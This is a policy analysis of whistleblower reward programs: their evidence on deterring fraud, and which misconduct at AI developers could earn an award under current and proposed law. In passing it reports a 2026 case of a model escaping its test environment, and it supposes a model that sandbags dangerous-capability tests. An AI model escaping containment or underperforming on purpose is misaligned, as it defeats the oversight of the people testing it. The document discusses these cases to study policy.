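Both results rely on the F-score, a statistical estimate of how likely a company is to have misstated its accounts. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) developed it in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* by studying 676 companies that had misstated their results, which they identified from 2,190 SEC enforcement releases. These companies tended to have high accruals, such as sales recorded as income before the customer has paid. A larger share of their assets had values that depended on managers' assumptions, and they were often raising money from investors.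 The F-score combines such signs into one number, where 1 means average risk and 2 means twice the average.

More than half of the misstating companies scored at least 1.4, compared with 20% of all listed companies. The score is therefore useful for deciding which accounts to examine, but most companies with high scores have probably done nothing illegal. If 100 of 10,000 companies were misstating their accounts, about 2,000 would score at least 1.4, and only 50 or so of those would be misstating their accounts.

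The F-score also rises for up to three years before a misstatement. Dechow and colleagues think this is partly because managers use all the flexibility the accounting rules allow before they break them. A 12% to 22% fall in the score could therefore mean that managers became more cautious within the rules, and that fraud fell by less. Because the score is based on SEC cases, it may also miss kinds of fraud that the agency rarely catches.

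Berger and Lee nevertheless use the middle of their range, 17%, to estimate the fraud prevented. They combine it with rough estimates by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud and that the expected cost of fraud is 1.7% of market value a year. A 17% reduction in fraud would prevent it at 1.9% of large companies and save 0.29% of market value, or $29 million a year for a company worth $10 billion. These figures are right only if fraud falls in proportion to the F-score, which nobody has shown.

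### What else changed in 2010 and 2011

The reward program was one of many changes around this time. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection against retaliation, gave shareholders advisory votes on executive pay, and made it easier for the SEC to fine people in its own proceedings. The SEC had just reorganized its enforcement division into specialized units. Companies were also recovering from the financial crisis, which affected their sales, inventories and fundraising, and therefore their F-scores.

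The comparison removes these influences only if they affected both groups of companies equally. Large state pension funds own shares in most big companies, so the newly exposed companies were probably smaller on average, and smaller companies may have recovered differently.

The design also assumes that managers took the state laws seriously. If few of them knew that an accounting fraud could lead to a suit on behalf of a pension fund, the SEC program was new to both groups, and something else must explain the difference between them. But if the program also made companies already covered by state laws more cautious, its full effect was larger than the estimate.

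Wiedman and Zhu summarize a second test in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). They estimated each company's normal level of accruals from its cash flows, sales growth and equipment, and treated any departure from that level as a sign of aggressive reporting. In data from 2006 to 2014, these abnormal accruals were about 11% lower at American listed companies after the program began than before. A separate estimate of the probability of fraud also fell.

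A simple comparison of before and after is weak evidence here, because the earlier years include the financial crisis, when many companies' accounts looked abnormal. Wiedman and Zhu therefore added three comparisons:

- Abnormal accruals did not fall significantly at health-care companies, which already faced rewarded whistleblowers under the False Claims Act.
- Aggressive reporting fell more at American companies than at Canadian ones, which the SEC program was less likely to affect.
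- Among 224 companies with ratings for their internal reporting systems, it fell more where those systems were weaker.

The third comparison is the most persuasive, because employees who cannot get their company to listen have more reason to go to the SEC. The other two are less convincing. The False Claims Act does not reward employees for exposing inflated profits, so it gave health-care companies little reason to have already corrected their accounting. Health care also suffered less than most industries in the crisis, and Canada less than the United States, so both had less abnormal accounting to recover from.

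The two studies cover the same country and period and infer fraud from similar accounting data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws* instead used tax revenue to study New York's 2010 extension of its false claims law to state taxes. It found that the extension raised revenue by 7.7%, or $281 million a year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Study Finds Immense Deterrence Effect from Tax Whistleblower Law*. Those figures imply a base of about $3.6 billion, far less than New York's total tax revenue, so they probably refer only to taxes on companies.

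### Medicare spending after the lawsuits

The largest estimate of deterrence comes from Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, which studies four kinds of alleged Medicare fraud. Whistleblowers' suits over these practices led to $1.9 billion in settlements with hundreds of hospitals and other companies. The study estimates that the suits also saved Medicare $18.9 billion over the following five years, as the sued companies and others like them changed how they billed.

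To calculate the savings, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. The estimate comes from a synthetic control, a mix of other kinds of Medicare spending that relators had not yet challenged, weighted to closely follow the disputed spending before the first suit. Fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, so the method can also match it with spending that grew in the same way a few years earlier or later. The estimated saving is the gap between the mix and actual spending after the suit. Leder-Luis discounted future savings by 10% a year and, where patients could receive a substitute treatment, subtracted any increase in spending on it.

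| Alleged practice | Settlements | Estimated saving | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating claims for exceptionally expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.90 |
| Admitting patients to hospital unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.10 |
| Keeping spine-surgery patients overnight unnecessarily | $214 million | $281 million | $1.30 |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | –$42 million | –$0.07 |

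The first case accounts for 92% of the savings. It concerned outlier payments, which are supplements that Medicare pays when a patient costs a hospital far more than usual. Hospital companies, including Tenet Healthcare, allegedly manipulated their cost records to collect more of them. Without this case, the settlements total $987 million and the savings about $1.5 billion, a much smaller but still good result.

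Before the first suit against Tenet in November 2002, outlier payments had passed $500 million a month, and the main estimate assumes they would have kept rising at about the same rate. Assuming instead that spending on all four practices would have stayed at its average for the year before each suit gives a total saving of $5.56 billion. Another version of the analysis, which removes changes common to all the types of spending, gives $27.6 billion.

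Some of the fall in outlier payments might have happened without the suit. Tenet received a lot of bad publicity over the payments in the days before the relator filed, though Leder-Luis suggests that news of the suit may have leaked. Medicare also changed its payment formula in 2003, which made the alleged manipulation harder. If the suit prompted that change, the resulting savings are an effect of the suit, but officials could have acted on the publicity alone.

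The Botox case shows that a large settlement can have no deterrent effect. The manufacturer, Allergan, settled claims that it had promoted the drug for headaches and other unapproved uses. About two months later, the Food and Drug Administration approved it for migraine, and Medicare's spending on it continued to grow.

These four cases are not typical of qui tam suits. Leder-Luis chose the practices with the largest settlements for which suitable Medicare data existed, and they account for about 7% of the value of all health-care settlements. Only 35.7% of the health-care suits in the study's wider data recovered any money. A suit that fails probably deters little, and other clinics may not notice a settlement with one small clinic. The program's total savings therefore can't be estimated by multiplying all settlements by ten. The estimate for these four cases leaves out savings after five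 years and any effect on other kinds of fraud, so their true savings could be larger.

The study measures what enforcement saved, compared with no enforcement. It does not show how many of these relators would have come forward without an award, or whether government auditors would eventually have found the same practices.

### Bigger penalties when insiders come forward

Insiders may also help the government punish fraud it has already found. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched SEC and Justice Department cases with employees' complaints of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. Of the 658 cases, 22.5% involved a whistleblower, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The table shows the average outcomes predicted by the study's model, as reported in ASU News' *Whistleblowers help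 regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017).

| Outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties for employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers advise caution about these amounts because a few enormous cases distort the averages. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), used a larger set of cases going back to 1978 and put the increase in company penalties at $77 million, more than three times the later figure. The estimated increase in prison terms barely changed, from about 22 months to 19, so that estimate seems more reliable.

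Whistleblowers could cause these differences by giving investigators documents and explaining who knew what. But employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. The study adjusts for many signs of a serious case, including harm to innocent parties, how widespread the misconduct was and whether the company cooperated. The earlier draft also gave more weight to comparisons between similar cases, and the association remained. Neither method can adjust for things the researchers could not see. For example, an email in which an executive admits to the fraud could both persuade an employee to report it and lengthen the executive's sentence.

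Timing is another problem. In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the complaint came after the government's inquiry had begun. A large investigation lasts longer and involves more employees, so the company has more opportunities to retaliate against one of them. The size of the case could therefore cause the complaint, rather than the reverse. The researchers also could not see whether investigators used what these employees knew.

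The complaints date from 2002 to 2010, before the SEC program existed, so the study does not test rewards. It does suggest that insiders can help after an investigation has begun, which supports the SEC's policy of paying for help with existing cases. Some of the association is probably causal, since prosecutors need documents and testimony, but the figures in the table are best read as upper limits on the causal effect.

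### The costs of investigation, defense and compliance

The government's own costs are small compared with its recoveries. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on health-care qui tam suits in fiscal 2018. Nearly all of this, $99.1 million, is Justice Department spending on health-care fraud, including some FBI work on criminal cases that didn't involve relators. The settlements in the study's data span roughly 25 years and total $26.5 billion, of which relators received $4.2 billion. Even at the 2018 rate, 25 years of suits would have cost the government about $2.7 billion.

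These figures show that the program pays for itself from the government's point of view, but they don't measure its overall benefit to the public. A settlement moves money from a company to the government, and an award moves some of it on to the relator. Leder-Luis therefore does not count awards as a cost to society, and by the same reasoning a recovery is not a pure gain. Society gains more clearly when deterrence saves real resources. Preventing an unnecessary hospital stay frees a bed and a nurse's time, while preventing an inflated outlier payment mainly leaves taxpayers with money that would have gone to a hospital company.

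The costs to companies and relators are harder to estimate. By doubling the median cost of a malpractice case, the study estimates about $244,000 per suit, or $109 million for the 446 health-care suits filed in 2018. This is probably too low, because the median doesn't reflect how expensive the largest cases are, and a dispute like Janssen's can last more than a decade. If only 20 of the 446 suits cost $10 million each, the total would rise by almost $200 million.

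Even several times the study's figure would be small compared with the billions recovered. But money recovered from guilty companies does not reimburse innocent ones for their legal bills, so a program can have large total benefits and still treat some defendants unfairly.

Compliance costs fall on honest companies too. They may pay for hotlines, training and internal investigations to reduce the risk of a report to the government. Berger and Lee found that the SEC program had no significant effect on audit fees, according to Chicago Booth. Audit fees are only one of these costs, and the researchers did not try to measure the others.

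Wiedman and Zhu describe an earlier study in which American shares rose relative to Canadian and global ones around events leading up to the SEC program. This suggests that investors expected the program to help companies more than it cost them. However, many of those events probably also brought news about the rest of Dodd-Frank, so investors may have been reacting to that instead.

Fear of a lawsuit could also make doctors avoid treatments that patients need. Leder-Luis checked this for kyphoplasty, the spine procedure in the third Medicare case, using patients' medical histories to predict who would benefit. After the suits, patients were 7% less likely to receive the procedure if it was predicted to raise their risk of death, and 7% more likely to receive it if it was predicted to lower that risk. For this procedure at least, the suits seem to have improved doctors' choices while reducing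 what Medicare paid.

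## Which misconduct at AI developers could earn an award

An employee of an AI developer could earn an award today for exposing lies to investors or to a federal customer, but would probably earn nothing for exposing a breach of export controls or revealing that the company's leaders had secretly taken control of its models. However dangerous the conduct, an award requires that somebody broke a law, that the government or a relator can enforce it, that the wrongdoer pays, and that another law sets aside a share for the person who reported.

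| Misconduct | Law broken | Who can bring a case | What the wrongdoer pays | Insider's share today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading investors about safety or security | Securities law | SEC | Penalties and illegal profits | 10–30% if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| False certification to a federal agency | False Claims Act | Justice Department or a relator | Treble damages and penalties | Usually 15–30% |
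| Breaking export controls | Export control law | Commerce Department, or Justice Department for crimes | Fines | Usually none |
| Leaders secretly taking control of models | Possibly none | Possibly nobody | Possibly nothing | None without some other offense |

### Lies to investors

Suppose a developer raises $5 billion after telling investors that outside experts test every model before release. An employee knows that the company skipped the tests for its last two models. The SEC could treat the statement as fraud if a reasonable investor would have cared about it. The ban on securities fraud also applies to unlisted companies that raise money privately. If the employee reported this and the SEC collected $50 million, the employee would receive between $5 million and $15 million.

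Courts rarely treat a vague statement like "we take safety seriously" as fraud, because nobody can show it to be false. Investors may care less than the public about some dangers. Almost any investor would want to know that a rival had stolen the company's main model, but a risk to strangers might not matter to investors unless it could delay a product or lead to expensive lawsuits.

The SEC and the Justice Department have already brought cases over "AI-washing", which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes as false or misleading statements about a company's use of AI and what its AI can do. The same law covers both exaggerating what a product can do and hiding a danger.

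The SEC's interest in AI fraud is harder to judge. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the SEC set up a unit in February 2025 that targets fraud involving AI and other new technologies, and SEC examiners now check the accuracy of companies' claims about AI. Yet by March 2026 the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chair, Paul Atkins. Debevoise warns companies that the time limit for fraud charges extends beyond the current administration, so a tip the SEC doesn't act on now might still lead to a case and an award later.

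### False promises to a federal customer

AI developers also sell to the government. By 2024 OpenAI had partnerships with national security and defense agencies, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

Suppose an agency pays a developer $20 million in 24 monthly installments. The contract requires the developer to certify that it keeps the model's weights secure. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.) The developer signs the certification, although its managers know that dozens of people could copy the weights unnoticed. If the certification mattered to the agency's decision to pay, each invoice may be a false claim.

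The award depends on how much money the agency lost, not on how much harm a thief could do with the model. If a court finds that the insecure service was worth only $15 million, the agency lost $5 million and the treble damages are $15 million. Penalties of $20,000 per invoice add $480,000, so a relator's share of 15% to 30% would be between $2.3 million and $4.6 million. But if the court finds that the service was worth its full price, only the penalties remain, and the share falls to between $72,000 and $144,000.

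Insiders depend least on the government's interest in this case, because they can sue even if the government isn't interested. That independence may help less when the defendant supplies the military, because the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss a suit and, as Engstrom found, is less likely to join one against a leading defense contractor.

A provision of the defense authorization act for 2013 gives employees of federal contractors some protection if they report wrongdoing. A Senate bill to expand contractors' protections was on the House's schedule on November 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America.

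### Chips sent abroad

American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. AI developers mostly buy chips, so the insiders with the best evidence of smuggling will often work for distributors, server makers or data centers. But a developer could break the rules too, for example by shipping chips to a foreign affiliate without the required license.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these controls and can fine violators, but it has no program that gives informants a share of the fines. A separate Justice Department program pays informants from forfeited money, and a criminal case might qualify if the program covers that type of offense.

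The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would fill most of this gap. Under the House version, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a person whose original information leads to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10% to 30% of it. People who are not US citizens could qualify, which matters because much of the evidence is in foreign warehouses and offices. The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation by their employers.

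Awards could be large. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the office of Sen. Mike Rounds, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. A $100 million fine would bring an informant between $10 million and $30 million. The bureau would pay awards from a fund that it fills with fines, so IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, expects in its *Issue Brief* that the program will pay for itself. That seems likely if the violators are established companies with American assets. A network of front companies may disappear before it pays anything, and then the informant would receive nothing.

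### Leaders who take control of the models

Suppose a chief executive and two senior engineers train the company's best model to put their own interests first, and hide this from the board, the staff and the customers. They might use the model to gather damaging information about politicians, or wait until it is capable enough to help them seize power. An employee who discovers the hidden training could be reporting something far more serious than a false invoice.

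Yet the training itself may not break any law that carries a fine. The company owns the model, and its leaders normally have the authority to decide how to train it. If they deceived the board, they may have violated their duties to the company, but the company or its shareholders would have to sue, and any damages would go to the company. The recovery R in the inequality for an insider's decision is then zero, and so is the expected award, whatever percentage the law promises.

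Some other offense could bring the case within a reward program. The company may have told investors that nobody could change a model without review, or certified to a federal agency that its model contained no hidden instructions. The leaders might also use the model to break into other people's computers. But the award would be based only on that offense. If the SEC collected $2 million for the misleading statement to investors, the employee would receive between $200,000 and $600,000, even if the plan had threatened the whole country.

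Timing makes the problem worse because a report is most useful before the leaders have used the model for anything, when they are least likely to have committed an offense that carries a fine. If they have already gained political power, the employee can't be sure officials will still be willing to fine them. An award that arrives years later is a poor incentive when the accused may by then have influence over the agency that pays it.

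### Danger that breaks no law

Less dramatic conduct raises the same difficulty. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body, because federal protections for private workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing.

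The employee would not have received an award either. There was nothing to fine before the escape, and there never would have been if officials had acted on the warning in time. When an award is a share of a fine, people can earn one for exposing harm after a violation, but not for a warning that prevents the violation.

California has made some dangerous conduct unlawful. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that skips tests it promised can now break state law, and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

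SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so an award of 30% would be at most $300,000 for a single violation. Under a threshold like the SEC's, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, a single violation would earn nothing. An insider would have to prove several violations to earn a substantial sum, such as $3 million for ten violations at the maximum penalty.

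### OpenAI's confidentiality agreements

Even where an award is available, an employee may have signed an agreement that seems to rule it out. In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements, and on July 1 they wrote to the agency's chair asking for action. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and barred them from accepting government whistleblower payments, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. Employees who believe they have signed away any award have no financial reason to report.

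SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a company for imposing such an agreement even if it never silenced anyone. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, the whistleblowers' lawyers argued that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule and possibly two other federal laws, one on trade secrets and one on obstruction of justice.

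The complaint itself could therefore have earned an award. In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A penalty of that size against OpenAI would have entitled the whistleblowers to between $1.8 million and $5.4 million.

One of the whistleblowers' lawyers told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No public outcome seems to have followed. The SEC has since put less emphasis on such cases, according to Debevoise, so an employee who reported a similar agreement today would be less likely to receive an award than in 2024.

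The controversy had more effect on Congress. Five senators questioned OpenAI about its safety testing and employee agreements, and Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also wrote to the company. OpenAI had already backed away from requiring departing employees to agree never to criticize it, after press coverage of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign such an agreement. LawAI, a research institute, says the dispute helped convince lawmakers that the AI industry needed its own whistleblower law.

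### Which laws protect and which pay

Most of the new laws and bills protect whistleblowers but offer them no financial reward. The table shows their status as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Protection from retaliation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | For some employees | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill, not enacted | For employees and contractors | None |
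| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Senate passed it in May 2026; House had not enacted it | For people who report export violations | 10–30% of fines over $1 million |
| EU AI Act | Reporting channel open | Under the EU whistleblower directive | None |

SB 53 protects a narrow group, and a safety warning qualifies only if it concerns a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also happen in one of several listed ways, such as a model evading its developer's control. That is nearly the opposite of a model secretly obeying a few leaders, so SB 53 might not protect an employee who discovered the takeover in the fourth case.

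The law also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on older laws. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it protects reports of legal violations and not reports of dangers that break no law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

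The federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is broader. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and of violations of federal law involving AI. An employee who won a claim could get their job back, with double back pay and damages. An employee who revealed the secret takeover would be much more likely to be protected under this bill than under SB 53.

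However, the bill covers a danger only if the company failed to respond to it appropriately, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. An employer could cite almost any response, such as a meeting or a memo, to argue that the employee had no protection. The bill also does not protect outside researchers who test a developer's models without a paid contract. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but would not punish the company for writing one. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban modeled on the SEC's rule.

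The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no awards. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Congress usually adds awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI. Setting standards first makes sense, because a program that pays whistleblowers a share of fines needs rules that carry fines.

Congress now has several proposals for such rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, which would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI bill, the government could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If a developer secretly exceeded such a limit, an insider would have a definite violation to report. None of the three bills had become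 law by early December.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act, runs a reporting channel that *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the first in the world to specialize in AI. The EU's whistleblower directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. SEC tipsters have no comparable right to hear back. A guaranteed reply may matter to an employee who doubts that anyone will read a report, even without payment.

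### Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) make the most detailed case for rewards in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They propose a government office that would take reports of violations of AI rules and pay whistleblowers a percentage of the sanctions. They suggest the SEC's range as a model, but would pay a higher percentage unless the sanctions are very large, because AI employees may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. They would always keep the award smaller than the sanction, so that a company and an employee could not profit by arranging a violation, paying the fine and sharing the award.

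Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases since 1970. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% had a financial one. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample shows that people often report without a reward, but not whether a reward would lead more people to report. It also leaves out everyone who stayed silent. Beri and Baker base their claim that rewards work mainly on economic models, experiments and the record of the SEC program, so their cases add little to the evidence from fraud cases.

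Ganz and Koch set out what an AI whistleblower law should contain, including safeguards for employees' stock and visas, but they do not recommend awards.

One objection to awards is that the standards are too uncertain. While an accountant can compare an invoice with a delivery record, an AI researcher may have to guess whether an unreleased model is dangerous enough to break a rule, and equally competent colleagues may disagree. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and propose an advice service to help employees decide whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

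Advice would help the employee, but the official or judge who decides the case faces the same uncertainty, and penalties for lying work poorly when courts often make mistakes. Awards for reporting breaches of a vague duty to be safe would run into this problem. The problem would be much smaller for a clear duty, such as running a specified test before release, because records can show whether the company ran the test.

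Companies also worry about their trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* treats this as a real trade-off, since the evidence for a safety report may include training methods that competitors want. Federal law already protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence solely to report a suspected violation of law, so the objection is stronger against disclosures to the press than against tips to an agency. But this protection would not cover someone who reports a danger without suspecting a violation, so a program that paid for such reports would need a new exemption.

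An agency might also fail to understand the reports it receives. Suppose an employee reports that a model performs badly on purpose when testers examine it for dangerous skills. To check this, officials would need access to the model, a lot of computing power and people who know how to run the tests. Ganz and Koch argue that the law will be less effective unless agencies have such expertise or can easily get it. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. Paying for AI reports before hiring people who can assess them would probably repeat the SEC's failure with Harry Markopolos.

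AI could also increase the number of tips. Schneier on Security's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* compares rewards to tax farming, in which private contractors collected taxes for profit, and warns that the potential for abuse will grow when people seeking awards use AI. AI agents could let many more people file in bulk, as the SEC's two mass filers did, and each tip could look plausible enough to need careful reading.

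Rivals might use the program too. A developer about to release a competing model could gain far more from a government investigation of its rival than from any award, especially if officials could delay the rival's launch. An agency could ask anyone who reports to disclose financial ties to rival companies, and check reports from people with such ties more carefully before delaying a release. Refusing to pay competitors would do little to deter them, because the award would not be their main motive. Ignoring all their reports would also be unwise, since competitors' qui tam suits often succeed.

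Beri and Baker identify a political risk in their own proposal. Developers might resist audits by arguing that a generous reward program already gives the government a way to find out about violations. They therefore suggest introducing rewards gradually, perhaps starting with a few laws. Rewards would be a poor substitute for audits, because an auditor can find problems that no employee has noticed.

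## How large equity stakes change the decision

An employee who expects a report to cost them $10 million in company stock would need a case worth about $270 million to break even, assuming odds of success and award percentages like those in False Claims Act suits. Very few cases are that large. For well-paid employees of AI developers, protecting their stock would probably encourage more reporting than raising awards, and it would cost the government less. The break-even amount would be lower for a colleague who has sold all their shares or never had any.

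### What employees of AI developers own

AI developers pay much of their employees' compensation in stock or options that vest over several years, often four. Employees who leave lose whatever has not yet vested. They own the stock that has vested, but they may not be able to sell it. Google and Meta employees can sell vested shares on the stock market, but employees of an unlisted company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and the company decides who can take part.

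OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. Someone due to receive that amount in each of the next three years would have $4.5 million unvested, or $9 million if the share price then doubled. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Many of them therefore already have cash, while newer colleagues may have only equity they can't yet sell.

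On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A listing would eventually let its employees sell vested shares freely, though the banks that organize a listing commonly make employees wait several months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's $80 billion paper loss to its rising share price, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. When a share price rises that fast, an employee's unvested stock can be worth several times what the company promised when it hired them.

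### How a report can cost an employee stock

A report can reduce an employee's wealth in three ways. The company may dismiss the employee before some stock vests. It may cancel vested stock, or keep the employee from ever selling it. And the report may lower the value of any stock the employee keeps.

Let U be the value of the unvested stock and V the value of the vested stock that the employee cannot yet sell. Let f be the chance that reporting costs the employee the unvested stock, g the chance that it costs them the vested stock, and x the fraction by which the report lowers the share price. The expected equity loss, E, is

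E = f × U + g × V + x × [(1 − f) × U + (1 − g) × V]

This is added to the other personal costs in C.

Suppose an engineer has $12 million of unvested stock and $10 million of vested stock. The engineer thinks there is a 50% chance of losing the unvested stock and a 10% chance of losing the vested stock, and expects the share price to fall by 20%. The expected loss from forfeiture is $6 million of unvested stock and $1 million of vested stock. The engineer keeps $15 million of stock on average, and the 20% fall reduces its value by $3 million, so E is $10 million.

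The 50% is a guess, somewhat above the 37% of employees in the qui tam suits who said their company had fired them. The 20% is about the average fall in share price in the two days around exposure of the large frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Other allegations have had smaller effects. *Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal) found an average fall of 2.8% over five days after employees' allegations became public, and 7.3% when the allegations concerned manipulated earnings. With a fall of 7.3%, the engineer's expected loss would be $8.1 million, most of it from the risk of dismissal.

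The formula may overstate the loss. A rival developer might hire the engineer and grant new stock, although it might also hesitate to hire someone known for reporting an employer. And if a journalist would have exposed the misconduct a month later, the share price would have fallen even without the engineer's report. But the formula uses today's share price, so it understates the loss as seen by an employee who expects the price to triple.

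### The recovery needed to offset the loss

If the equity loss were the only cost, an award would offset it when p × s × R equals E, so the recovery has to be

R = E / (p × s)

With an 18.5% chance of success and a 20% share, p × s is 3.7%. The table shows the recovery an employee would need in three situations. The last column uses more favorable assumptions, which might fit an employee with strong evidence who receives the SEC's maximum share.

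| Expected loss | Recovery needed, 18.5% chance and 20% share | Same, with payment after four years | Recovery needed, 50% chance and 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in stock | $270 million | $329 million | $67 million |
| $1 million in stock | $27 million | $33 million | $6.7 million |
| No stock, but $500,000 in lost pay | $13.5 million | $16.4 million | $3.3 million |

The third column discounts the award by 5% a year. The last row describes an employee who has already sold all their equity and would lose a year's salary of $500,000. A former employee who has sold all their equity and has a secure job elsewhere may have almost nothing to lose, so even a small award could exceed the loss.

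The 18.5% and 20% come from False Claims Act suits and only illustrate the scale of the problem, because there is no record of award cases against AI developers from which to estimate the odds. Still, $270 million is about a quarter of all monetary relief in the SEC's enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. Under California's SB 53, reaching that amount would take about 270 violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each, even if the state paid a 20% award.

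Stock also gives employees a much stronger reason to delay than the growth of an award does. Suppose an employee has $3 million of stock that vests in four months, and reporting now would bring a 50% chance of losing it. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $1.5 million. If the fraud would bring a recovery of $50 million, the expected award is $1.85 million. With a 2% monthly risk that someone else reports first and a 1% monthly discount rate, waiting four months reduces the value of that expected award by only about $220,000. An employee who thinks only about money would wait, and might then wait again for the next vesting date.

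### Stock options at misreporting companies

The closest evidence on whether stock keeps employees quiet comes from ordinary companies accused of misstating their accounts. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied options granted to employees below the executive level. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $80 and the share trades at $100, the option would bring a $20 profit. A 20% fall in the share price would wipe out that profit, so options expose employees to bad news much more than ordinary shares do.

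The researchers used shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011 to identify companies that had allegedly misreported. They found 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 company-years of alleged violations, according to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches. They compared these companies with all the companies in a large executive-pay database that had no alleged violation. The table shows option grants as a percentage of the company's shares, as reported by Posner (2016).

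| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees |
|---|---|
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, from the start of the violation to its discovery | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after the violation became public | 1.67% |
| During the violation, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the violation, where no employee did | 2.44% |

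Companies where nobody blew the whistle had granted 78% more options than those where somebody did. Employees at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total, equal to 6.14% of the company's shares, compared with 3.47% at the others. The researchers argue that managers grant options to discourage employees from reporting.

The figures only partly support this explanation. Before any violation began, misreporting companies already granted more options than the comparison companies, by 0.55 percentage points. The gap was 0.87 points during the violation, so most of it cannot be a response to the misreporting. The last two rows are also both below the 2.49% average for misreporting companies, so they must cover a different set of companies or years.

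The amounts per person seem small too. Suppose a misreporting company is worth $1 billion and has 2,000 ordinary employees. Grants of 2.44% would give each of them options on about $12,200 of stock, compared with $6,850 at 1.37%, and they would normally profit by only a fraction of these sums. A difference of a few thousand dollars seems unlikely to have often decided whether someone risked a career. The grants may have gone mainly to the few people who knew about the misreporting, but we cannot tell this from company-wide averages.

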